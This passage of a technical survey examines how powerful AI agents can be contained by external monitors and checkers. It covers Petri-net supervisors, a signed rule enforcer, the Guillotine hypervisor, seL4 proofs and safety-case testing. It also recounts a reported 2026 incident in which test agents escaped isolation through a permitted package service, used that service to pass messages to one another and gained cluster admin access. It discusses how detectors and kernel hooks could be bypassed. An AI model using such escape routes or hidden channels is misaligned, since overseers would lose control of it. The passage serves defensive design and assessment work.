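A permissive supervisor can require more model calls than a stricter one when an agent repeats forbidden requests. Suppose an agent can either finish a task directly or first open a folder, where a hidden instruction makes it keep asking for something forbidden. Opening the folder is safe, so the most permissive supervisor allows it. If the agent opens the folder half the time, and 99% of its requests after that are for the forbidden action, Gu and Zhu's formula gives an average of 51 model calls per task. A supervisor that refuses to let the agent open the folder needs an average of two.

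They therefore show how to calculate which extra refusals would save calls overall, given an estimate of what the agent is likely to request. A bad estimate can waste many calls, but it cannot make the system unsafe, because the calculation only removes actions from the safe list.

All of this runs in the agent's harness, which is ordinary software. Gu and Zhu call their checker a kernel, but it is neither an operating-system kernel nor a hypervisor. They assume that sandboxing already confines the agent's programs to a restricted environment. Something other than the checker must therefore stop the agent from altering or bypassing the net.

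### A rule enforcer on a separate device

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts the check on a separate controller. In its main example, a car's AI has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. The AI sends commands to the controller, where a "rule enforcement module" passes each one on, replaces it with a safe alternative or does nothing.

The rules are separate from the module's code, so traffic experts could revise them without reprogramming the module. Before the controller loads the module or a set of rules, it checks a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key stays inside a chip on a USB device, and the computers used for signing are offline. The system can also require several people to sign. If an AI changed even one character of a rule, the signature would become invalid and the module would reject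 the file.

Wang and colleagues allow the module's decisions to depend only on its current inputs, with no memory, so that the module is easy to verify. This is enough to enforce a speed limit, but a rule such as "one deployment per approval" requires a count. Another trusted component would have to keep that count and supply it to the module as an input, as the Petri net does.

In one test of the prototype, a program posing as a malicious AI tried to open the device file that controls the car's actuators. A hook in the Linux kernel, which is code that runs whenever a program opens a file, refused access to every program except the rule enforcement module. It refused even programs with administrator rights.

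Unlike a hypervisor, a kernel hook is protected only by the kernel it runs in, so an intruder who took over that kernel could remove it. The published code also recognises the device only by its file name, so it might not protect the same device under a second name. In the full design, the separation between the AI's computer and the controller provides most of the protection, and the hook is a further barrier on the controller. The access test did not include an attempt to break into the controller from the AI's computer.

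Wang and colleagues also present a formal proof that every command that reaches the car is acceptable, even if the AI has unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions. The proof assumes that:

- the AI and the system it controls are on separate devices;
- the AI cannot attack the hardware physically;
- people can write rules that make every command acceptable in every state;
- the module carries out those rules correctly, and the cryptography works as intended.

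The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. If some set of rules turns every command into an acceptable one, and the module applies those rules, then the module can only output acceptable commands. The cryptographic steps add assurance that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed. This is useful, but it does not help with deception or hidden backdoors, because nobody knows how to write rules that prevent them.

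The main experiment is small and involves no files or networks. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, planned routes through grids with blocked squares. It succeeded in 90% of trials on 3-by-3 grids, 70% on 5-by-5 grids and 10% on 7-by-7 grids. When the module rejected moves onto blocked squares and prompted the model to try again, the model succeeded every time. The rule was complete and trivial to check, and the model was making mistakes rather than trying to get past the module, so the result supports only the easiest use of the design.

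### Guillotine

The Guillotine proposal gives the hypervisor processor cores of its own and treats the AI as a possible enemy from the start. Mickens and colleagues assume that a trained model is already running and may study its surroundings to find a way out. An operator would load and run such a model as follows:

1. **Check the machine.** A control console, connected to the hypervisor by dedicated wiring, verifies that the hardware and the hypervisor are genuine before it sends the model to them.
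2. **Separate the cores.** The model's code runs only on "model cores", and the hypervisor runs only on "hypervisor cores" with their own memory and caches. No wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can read and change the model's memory while the model cores are halted.
3. **Lock the executable memory.** The hypervisor configures the model cores so that the model can neither change its program code nor mark new areas of memory as code. The aim is to keep the model from rewriting itself into something more capable.
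4. **Mediate every device.** The model can reach a network, disk or graphics processor (GPU) only through a "port", a permission to use one particular device. It writes a request in a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core. That core examines the request and, if it seems reasonable, operates the device itself and writes back the result. The hardware limits the rate of signals, so that the model cannot tie up the hypervisor with them.
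5. **Watch and intervene.** A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase traces left in its caches or switch it off.

Locking memory would not stop a model from writing and running new Python scripts if an interpreter were already on its cores, because the interpreter reads programs as data. The lock would stop those scripts from becoming new machine code, but they could still do anything the interpreter allows. Designers would have to leave the interpreter out or treat its scripts as requests that need checking.

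The hypervisor also identifies itself when it connects to another computer, as a warning that the connection may involve a dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, which is meant to stop models from improving one another.

Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal restrictions |
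| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machines |

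The hypervisor can move to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators oversee the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, while loosening it takes five. If an AI won over four of them, those four could not loosen the isolation, and the other three could still shut the AI down. If it won over five, it could loosen the isolation, and the remaining two could not tighten it. As written, the rule would also let three mistaken or malicious administrators destroy the data centre, so an operator might well want a larger majority for the last two levels.

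The console and the hypervisor cores send each other regular signals, called heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The drone's temporal enforcer also acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive, by making the drone hover. Going offline is not equivalent to hovering, because it stops the model's computation but doesn't undo a payment or remove a program that the model has already copied to another company's server.

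Mickens and colleagues proposed Guillotine in a workshop paper. They report no prototype and no measurements of its speed or cost, and they don't show that the parts work together. They acknowledge that discussion of such dangerous models was speculative when they wrote.

### The judgement inside the trusted part

Guillotine specifies in detail what the hypervisor can do to a model, but leaves the decision of when to act to a misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box and include in the trusted computing base. They suggest several methods the detector might use, such as looking for suspicious prompts, removing harmful content from answers, or altering the model's internal calculations when they enter a dangerous region. Many such methods use trained models or depend on patterns found in them.

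The hypervisor is therefore a fixed mechanism that acts on a detector's judgement, which may change or be wrong. It can be relied on to cut off the network after an alarm, but the detector won't raise one if it mistakes a fraudulent email for a routine one. Self-driving cars have the same problem when their monitor needs a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of harmful requests, independently each time. If it only blocks the requests it catches, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the agent off at the first alarm reduces that to 10%, because its first harmful request then has to get past the detector. But false alarms will also cut the agent off. If one innocent request in 1,000 causes an alarm, an agent that makes 2,000 requests a day will lose its connection about twice a day.

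Mickens and colleagues reply that the best detector depends on the model and its work, so the hypervisor should support many kinds. This divides the engineering reasonably but leaves the hardest part unsolved. A partial remedy, as with a robot's learned monitor, is to let the detector add restrictions to the fixed rules but not remove any. The system is still no more reliable than the detector against deception and other harms that only the detector can recognise.

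### Which layer does what

The proposals are easy to confuse because each has a small trusted program that checks a powerful AI. They run in different places:

| Proposal | Where the check runs | What keeps the AI from altering or avoiding it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowaczyk's gateway and supervisor | The agent's own software | Limited permissions for each tool | An invented example |
| Gu and Zhu's Petri net | The agent's harness | A sandbox, which it assumes | A proof and a scripted simulation |
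| Wang and colleagues' rule module | A separate controller | Separate hardware, signatures and a kernel hook | A proof and small experiments |
| Guillotine | A hypervisor on its own cores | Separate memory and wiring | A design on paper |

A designer could combine them. The release agent's language model and tools might run in one virtual machine, connected only to a second one. The second virtual machine would run the Petri net, hold the passwords for the deployment service and make every outside call. The hypervisor would keep the two apart and cut the connection when a person ordered it. This arrangement resembles the Pisa pendulum, with the deployment service in place of the motor. It needs no special hardware, but the agent and the monitor would still share a processor, which Guillotine is meant to avoid.

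### The 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI reached systems outside an environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, they reached the internet mainly through previously unknown flaws in an internal package service that they had permission to use. That route did not require them to break a hypervisor.

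Each agent in the test ran in a container and could download software through the package service. One agent broke out of its container and gained full control inside the surrounding virtual machine. The network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet, but it got out by exploiting the package service, which had internet access.

A stronger hypervisor would not have closed that route. A rule that allowed connections only to the package service wouldn't have closed it either, because the agent obeyed that rule. The safety of a list of allowed addresses depends on what the service at each address can do for the agent. A store of packages that staff had downloaded in advance, with no outside connection of its own, would have been much safer.

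Agents also used the package service to leave one another messages. Guillotine's ban on connections between its hypervisors would not cover this, because each agent connected only to an ordinary service.

However, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents later gained administrator access to a computing cluster that supported the company's virtual machine environments. An intruder who can manage virtual machines may be able to change their settings without breaking the hypervisor. The management software and its passwords therefore belong in the trusted computing base, and the agent should have no network path to them.

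### Cost, accelerators and lost usefulness

Guillotine would be expensive because it needs new processors, tamper-resistant enclosures, regular inspections and seven administrators. Mickens and colleagues argue that some parts become simpler, since a model core needs neither a second address translation nor a special mode for a hypervisor. They also suggest that the law could require such hypervisors for the most dangerous models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use them. But a simpler core still has to be designed and manufactured, and the legal incentive depends on governments. For most agents, a second virtual machine or a separate computer is more realistic.

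Access to accelerators is a harder technical problem. GPUs do most of a large model's computing, and in Guillotine the model can use them only by sending requests through a hypervisor core, which adds delay. Ordinary data centres often avoid this delay by letting a virtual machine operate a device directly, but Mickens and colleagues forbid it because the hypervisor must see every exchange. The delay might be small if each request started a long calculation, and large if the hypervisor inspected every step of the model's work. Without a prototype, nobody can tell from the proposal how large it would be.

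Guillotine's most detailed controls, such as pausing a core and reading its memory, apply to the model's ordinary processor cores, but much of a large model's working data is in the GPU's memory. A designer would need equally strong controls there, or would have to accept that the hypervisor can monitor the model's requests better than its calculations.

Many people want agents because they can handle tasks that nobody has planned in detail, and every fixed list of permitted actions limits that ability. For example, an agent that may contact only ten addresses cannot look up an unfamiliar error message. One option is to make the limits depend on what an action can damage. The agent might read a large collection of saved web pages and change files freely in a disposable copy of a project, while anything that leaves the copy goes through the monitor. The release agent could then try a hundred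 different repairs, and the net would need to check only the few requests that lead to a deployment.

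## Checking a finished system

An override controller protects the machine only if several different conditions hold at the same time. An assessor deciding whether the evidence supports the safety claim therefore needs more than a verified hypervisor or a long record of safe flights.

### Breaking down the safety claim

No evidence could settle whether a drone "is safe", because the phrase is too vague. An assessor can test the claim that the drone stays inside its fence whatever its AI control application does. That claim holds only if every statement in this table is true:

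| Statement | Acceptable evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope is right | A hazard analysis, and a proof or calculation that every permitted state has a safe action | Missing hazards, or a model that does not match the machine |
| The sensors are truthful | Error rates measured in all permitted conditions, and protection from forgery | Measurements only in good conditions |
| The check is correct | A proof that the installed program applies the written rule, or thorough tests and an independent review | A rule that tests the present state but not the command's result |
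| The fallback is safe | A proof, or trials from the edge of the envelope | Trials only from ordinary states |
| Intervention is timely | A worst-case analysis, with measurements under attack | The longest time seen on a quiet machine |
| Nothing bypasses the monitor | A list of every route to the actuators, and an attempt to use each one | Debug ports, radio links and management software |
| The AI cannot alter the monitor | A proof for the same hypervisor, processor and settings, and attacks from inside the guest | A proof for a different configuration |

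Good evidence for one statement does not make up for poor evidence for another. For example, a perfectly isolated monitor will still let the drone leave its permitted area if someone entered the wrong coordinates for the fence.

Reviewers can also easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, the attack test on the Pisa rover supports the claim about the check but provides little evidence on whether the AI can alter the monitor. Similarly, the pendulum's longest measured cycle does not establish a worst-case limit.

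Every envelope depends on certain conditions. If the drone's stopping distance assumes a tailwind of at most 8 metres per second, something has to detect a stronger wind. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a detector an environmental guard. Some guards are simple, such as a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly. It is much harder to detect that a scene differs subtly from an AI's training data. Developers can train a network to give a confidence value with each answer, but this value is not a probability, so they have to find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the tests whenever the network changes.

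The developer also has to explain why the parts are safe in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent failures, including the crashes linked to the Boeing 737's MCAS software, came at least partly from unexpected interactions between components that each met their requirements. The drone could fail in this way if its check covered only one period ahead, because the fallback can come almost two periods after the last command.

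Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a written list of "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater, such as a flight log showing the drone outside its fence, suggests that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence without showing that the claim is false. For example, all the test flights may have taken place in calm weather. The developer answers each defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim.

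Their own list of defeaters, compiled partly from workshops with outside experts, includes monitors that sometimes take too long, tests that leave out part of the envelope, and monitors that intervene so readily that they make the wider system unsafe. An assessor can start from this list and ask how the developer has answered each item. A developer that has recorded no defeaters has probably not looked for them.

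### Failures the monitor cannot catch

A monitor removes the need to trust the AI only if it can catch every dangerous failure. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) study a case where it cannot, involving an AI that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

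A simple monitor without any AI reads the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway, in which rising heat makes the battery produce still more heat. Like a sensor reading, a battery estimate can go out of range, differ from the true value by a constant amount, stick at a plausible value or swing back and forth. Skoglund and colleagues split the work of detecting these faults between the monitor and the AI component.

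The AI component therefore keeps some safety duties, and somebody has to produce evidence that it performs them. One method is fault injection, in which testers disturb the sensor inputs and measure how the estimate changes. These tests can reveal weaknesses but cannot provide the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby expect for critical components.

An assessor can find such leftover duties by listing the AI's possible failures and asking what catches each one. For a delivery drone, the list might begin like this:

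| Failure of the AI | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Flies too fast towards the fence | The logical enforcer |
| Sends no command | The temporal enforcer |
| Flies to the wrong house inside the fence | Nothing |
| Releases a parcel above a person | Nothing, unless the monitor controls the release |

The safety claim can leave out going to the wrong house, which is only a nuisance. Dropping a parcel on someone is a hazard, so the developer has to add a check, remove the AI's control of the release, or present evidence about the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby place safety cases on a spectrum by how much "credit" they take for the AI's own reliability. An assessor should find out how much credit a system's safety case takes, because a developer may rely on the AI without noticing. The Pisa team did this when they used the neural network's top speed to justify the rover's side zones.

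### What a proof of the hypervisor covers

Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program matches a precise description of what it should do. seL4 was the first operating-system kernel whose code had such a proof that a computer could check. Its proofs cover several properties:

- Functional correctness means that the C code does what the specification describes. This rules out many common faults, such as reading past the end of an array.
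- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission.
- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn information without permission.
- Binary correctness means that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Integrity matters most for keeping the AI from altering the monitor, but seL4 enforces whatever permissions the designer sets. If a configuration file gives the AI's guest access to the monitor's memory, the proof still holds but the monitor is unprotected. The assessor therefore has to check the permissions as well as the proof.

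The proofs also differ from one processor to another. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*:

| Processor and example board | Runs virtual machines? | Properties proved for the kernel's code |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 32-bit Arm, Tegra TK1 | Yes | Functional correctness |
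| 64-bit Arm, Jetson TX2 | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets, HiFive | No | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Functional correctness |

For an AI in a virtual machine, the 64-bit Arm version of seL4 has the strongest evidence. In March 2026, Heiser (2026, *seL4*) expected its confidentiality proof to be finished by the middle of the year, and the verification company Proofcraft has since completed it. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs of correct compilation for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V but not for 64-bit Arm, so an assessor of that version still has to trust the compiler.

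According to Heiser, the proofs apply only when seL4 runs on a single core. Giving the monitor its own core protects its processor time but takes the system outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multicore proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2028. In 2024, the developers fixed a fault that could crash the kernel when it ran virtual machines on several Arm cores. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes that combination as unverified and not thoroughly tested.

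If the monitor shares a core with the AI, the scheduler must ensure that the monitor gets enough processor time. The version of seL4 with strict time budgets now has a functional correctness proof on RISC-V, but only for a configuration that does not run virtual machines. The Arm proof is still in progress, and no configuration yet has a proof that covers both virtual machines and time budgets. A designer can partly avoid the problem by giving the monitor the highest priority, so that the AI cannot delay it by using up the processor, but the monitor must then be guaranteed to finish quickly.

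The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the code that manages caches and address translation. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its manuals describe and that nobody has tampered with it.

Devices that can write directly to memory are a larger gap for an AI system, because the proofs assume they are absent or well behaved. If the AI's guest has such a device, the monitor's protection depends on the IOMMU, which restricts the device's memory access. None of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so its settings need separate evidence.

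These proofs don't cover timing either. Researchers have separately calculated upper limits on how long seL4's own operations can take, first for an Arm processor that is now mostly obsolete and recently for open-source RISC-V processors. Heiser explains that the Arm analysis went out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. The proofs also don't rule out leaks through timing. Sison (2026) cites earlier tests that found x86 and Arm processors lacked the instructions needed to clear some of their internal state, which made certain leaks impossible to close.

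These assumptions have turned out to matter. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July 2026, fixed two faults that affected verified configurations:

- On 32-bit Arm without virtual machines, a program with enough permissions could crash the whole kernel through a cache operation.
- On Arm with virtual machines, one guest's kernel could, with careful timing, overwrite a register value that another guest was about to read. A monitor that ran as an ordinary program outside any guest kernel would not have had this problem.

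Neither fault contradicts the proofs, because both were in code that the proofs assume is correct. The same release fixed a far more serious fault in an unverified x86 version, which let a malicious guest and the program managing it run their own code in the kernel. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the proofs and fixed more problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. An assessor should therefore check which version the machine runs and whether anyone will update it.

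The drone's hypervisor, uberXMHF, has a narrower proof of memory isolation, so the modules its designers added need separate evidence. The assessor should also ask whether the proof covers the version for the Raspberry Pi's Arm processor or an earlier version for another type of processor.

Extending a proof takes a lot of work. The first functional correctness proof for seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a monitor that doubled the specification might quadruple the work. Designers of a system built on seL4 can leave the kernel's proof intact by running the monitor as a separate component outside the kernel, though they still have to verify the monitor.

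Formal verification of a hypervisor does not cover the envelope, the sensors or the fallback, so an assessor needs separate evidence for each.

### A test programme

Tests on the finished machine can find mistakes in the proofs' assumptions and in how the parts fit together. The testers need full control of the AI's guest, including its kernel, because the safety claim is meant to hold whatever that guest does. They should record commands at the actuators with separate equipment, since the log from a faulty monitor may also be wrong.

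| Test | What the testers do | Result that should fail the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the guest | Stop its kernel or trap it in an endless loop, at many points in the period and from many states | A period with no output or two outputs, a late fallback, or an exit from the envelope |
| Flood shared memory | Run the worst known attack programs on all the AI's cores, and make its devices write as fast as they can | Any trusted code that takes longer than the timing analysis assumed |
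| Delay and corrupt outputs | Send late, repeated, malformed and forbidden commands | Any such command that reaches the actuators, or a crash of the monitor |
| Feed false sensor data | Make readings stick, drift, jump, swing or arrive late | An unsafe command that the monitor approves |
| Force repeated overrides | Push against the limit for hours | A gradual drift across the limit, a monitor that stops working, or a fallback that becomes unsafe |

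The kernel-crash test on the Raspberry Pi is a good start, but one crash tests only one moment. If the call that delivers a command takes 5 microseconds, it fills one ten-thousandth of the drone's 50-millisecond period, so a thousand crashes at random moments would probably all miss it. The testers therefore have to trigger some crashes during the call itself.

The memory test should use the final configuration. Martins and Pinto warn that the way designers divide cache colours among the virtual machines can change every measurement significantly. The test should also fail the system for exceeding a timing estimate, even if it meets every deadline. If the analysis allows 2 milliseconds for a fallback and memory flooding stretches it to 2.3, the drone may still hover in time during the test, but the calculation meant to guarantee this in the worst case is wrong.

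Tests of late commands should focus on the time limit E. If E is 45 milliseconds, the testers should send commands at 44.9, 45 and 45.1 milliseconds, and at many times in between, because a mistake in the handover between the two enforcers might let both the AI's command and "hover" reach the autopilot in the same period.

A sensor fault can defeat both the check and the fallback. Suppose the drone is flying towards the fence at 5 metres per second when its position reading freezes at 20 metres inside. The drone reaches the fence in four seconds, and the logical enforcer approves about 80 commands on the way. Even if something then triggers "hover", an autopilot that relies on the same frozen reading may not detect that the wind is carrying the drone away. The system should fail this test unless another sensor reveals the fault in time or the safety claim explicitly excludes it. An excluded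 fault still needs an estimate of how often it will happen.

Repeated overrides can reveal faults that a short test misses. If the monitor counts rejections in a 16-bit counter, which can hold values up to 65,535, the counter will overflow in about 55 minutes at 20 rejections a second. Testers should continue until any counters have overflowed, the logs have filled up and the battery has run low, because the drone must be able to land safely even then.

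Testers should also try to break out of the guest and reach the actuators by every other route on the developer's list. A failed break-in is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they had.

### Failures with a shared cause

Developers often multiply two small probabilities to show that an accident is extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI tries to take the machine out of its envelope once per 1,000 hours, and the override controller fails once per 10,000 times it has to act. If the two failures are independent, the machine leaves its envelope once per 10 million hours.

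Now suppose that 1% of the AI's attempts have a cause that also defeats the override controller. A bad position sensor might make the AI fly towards the fence and make the monitor believe that the fence is far away. These cases alone produce one failure per 100,000 hours, about a hundred times the original rate. In general, the rate is

e × [c + (1 − c) × f],

where e is how often the AI tries to leave the envelope, c is the share of attempts whose cause also defeats the override, and f is the override's failure rate in the other cases. The next table shows the average time between failures for two override controllers, the second of which is ten times as reliable as the first.

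| Share with a common cause | Override fails 1 time in 10,000 | Override fails 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 5 million hours | 9.1 million hours |
| 0.1% | 910,000 hours | 990,000 hours |
| 1% | 99,000 hours | 99,900 hours |
| 10% | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

With a 1% share, making the override controller ten times better gains almost nothing. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help much more. The rate also depends on e, so retraining the AI can change it even if the monitor stays the same. A proof that the machine never leaves its envelope would not depend on e, but every proof makes assumptions about sensors and hardware that are sometimes false.

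The share of real attempts that have a common cause is hard to measure. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 real attempts without a failure, and at one per 1,000 hours, a single drone would need 34 years to produce them. Testers can force demands on the override much faster. By the same statistical rule that applies to testing an AI, about 30,000 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the override fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and at one trial every ten seconds, they take three and a half days. But forced demands can't replace real attempts, because the testers choose the causes and may not think of the one that matters.

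An assessor has to look for common causes of failure in the design and should list everything that both the AI and the monitor depend on, such as sensors, clocks, power supplies, maps and the assumptions of their engineers. In the pattern that Skoglund and colleagues use for the battery, the input signals go to both the AI and the monitor, so a faulty voltage sensor might give both a wrong reading.

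Adding more sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect objects with a precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. They expect rain to make several sensors worse at once, but the errors would probably differ between sensors, which would make them detectable. If an object was missing from the training data, all five sensors might miss it in the same way, and the vote would be no better than one sensor. They recommend using different types of input data and a separate computer for the monitor, or explicitly estimating how much the failures depend on one another.

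This arithmetic doesn't apply to an AI that works against the monitor. If the override fails in one situation out of 10,000, such an AI may look for that situation and return to it. The assessor then has to ask whether any such situation exists, and the average failure rate is little help in answering that.

### What standards ask for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the most general international document on the subject. Its scope includes using safety functions without AI to protect equipment that an AI controls, which is what an override controller does. It covers measures including supervision with constraints, redundancy, and mechanisms that detect a fault and switch to another component. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so following it does not certify a system as safe. *Functional Safety and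 Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of TR 5469, questions how it fits AI into a system's architecture and regards verifying such AI as an open problem. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440.

For cars, Skoglund and colleagues describe a division between two documents. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and the parts without AI, including a conventional monitor. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models. Cars with complex sensors such as cameras or radar may also need ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by an inadequate sensor or specification when nothing has broken. As the monitor catches more of the dangerous failures, more of the safety case can rest on the established methods of ISO 26262.

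ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for keeping aircraft systems with complex functions within safe bounds. It uses run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch to a trusted fallback.

June Andronick of Proofcraft reports in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a draft European standard for operating systems now accepts formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The standard supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. Without this change, the makers of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, such as the results of a program that scans source code for memory errors. Andronick proposed the change, and her company would benefit from it. Because the draft concerns operating system security, it could support the claim that an AI cannot alter its monitor,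 but an assessor would need other evidence that the monitor enforces the right limits.
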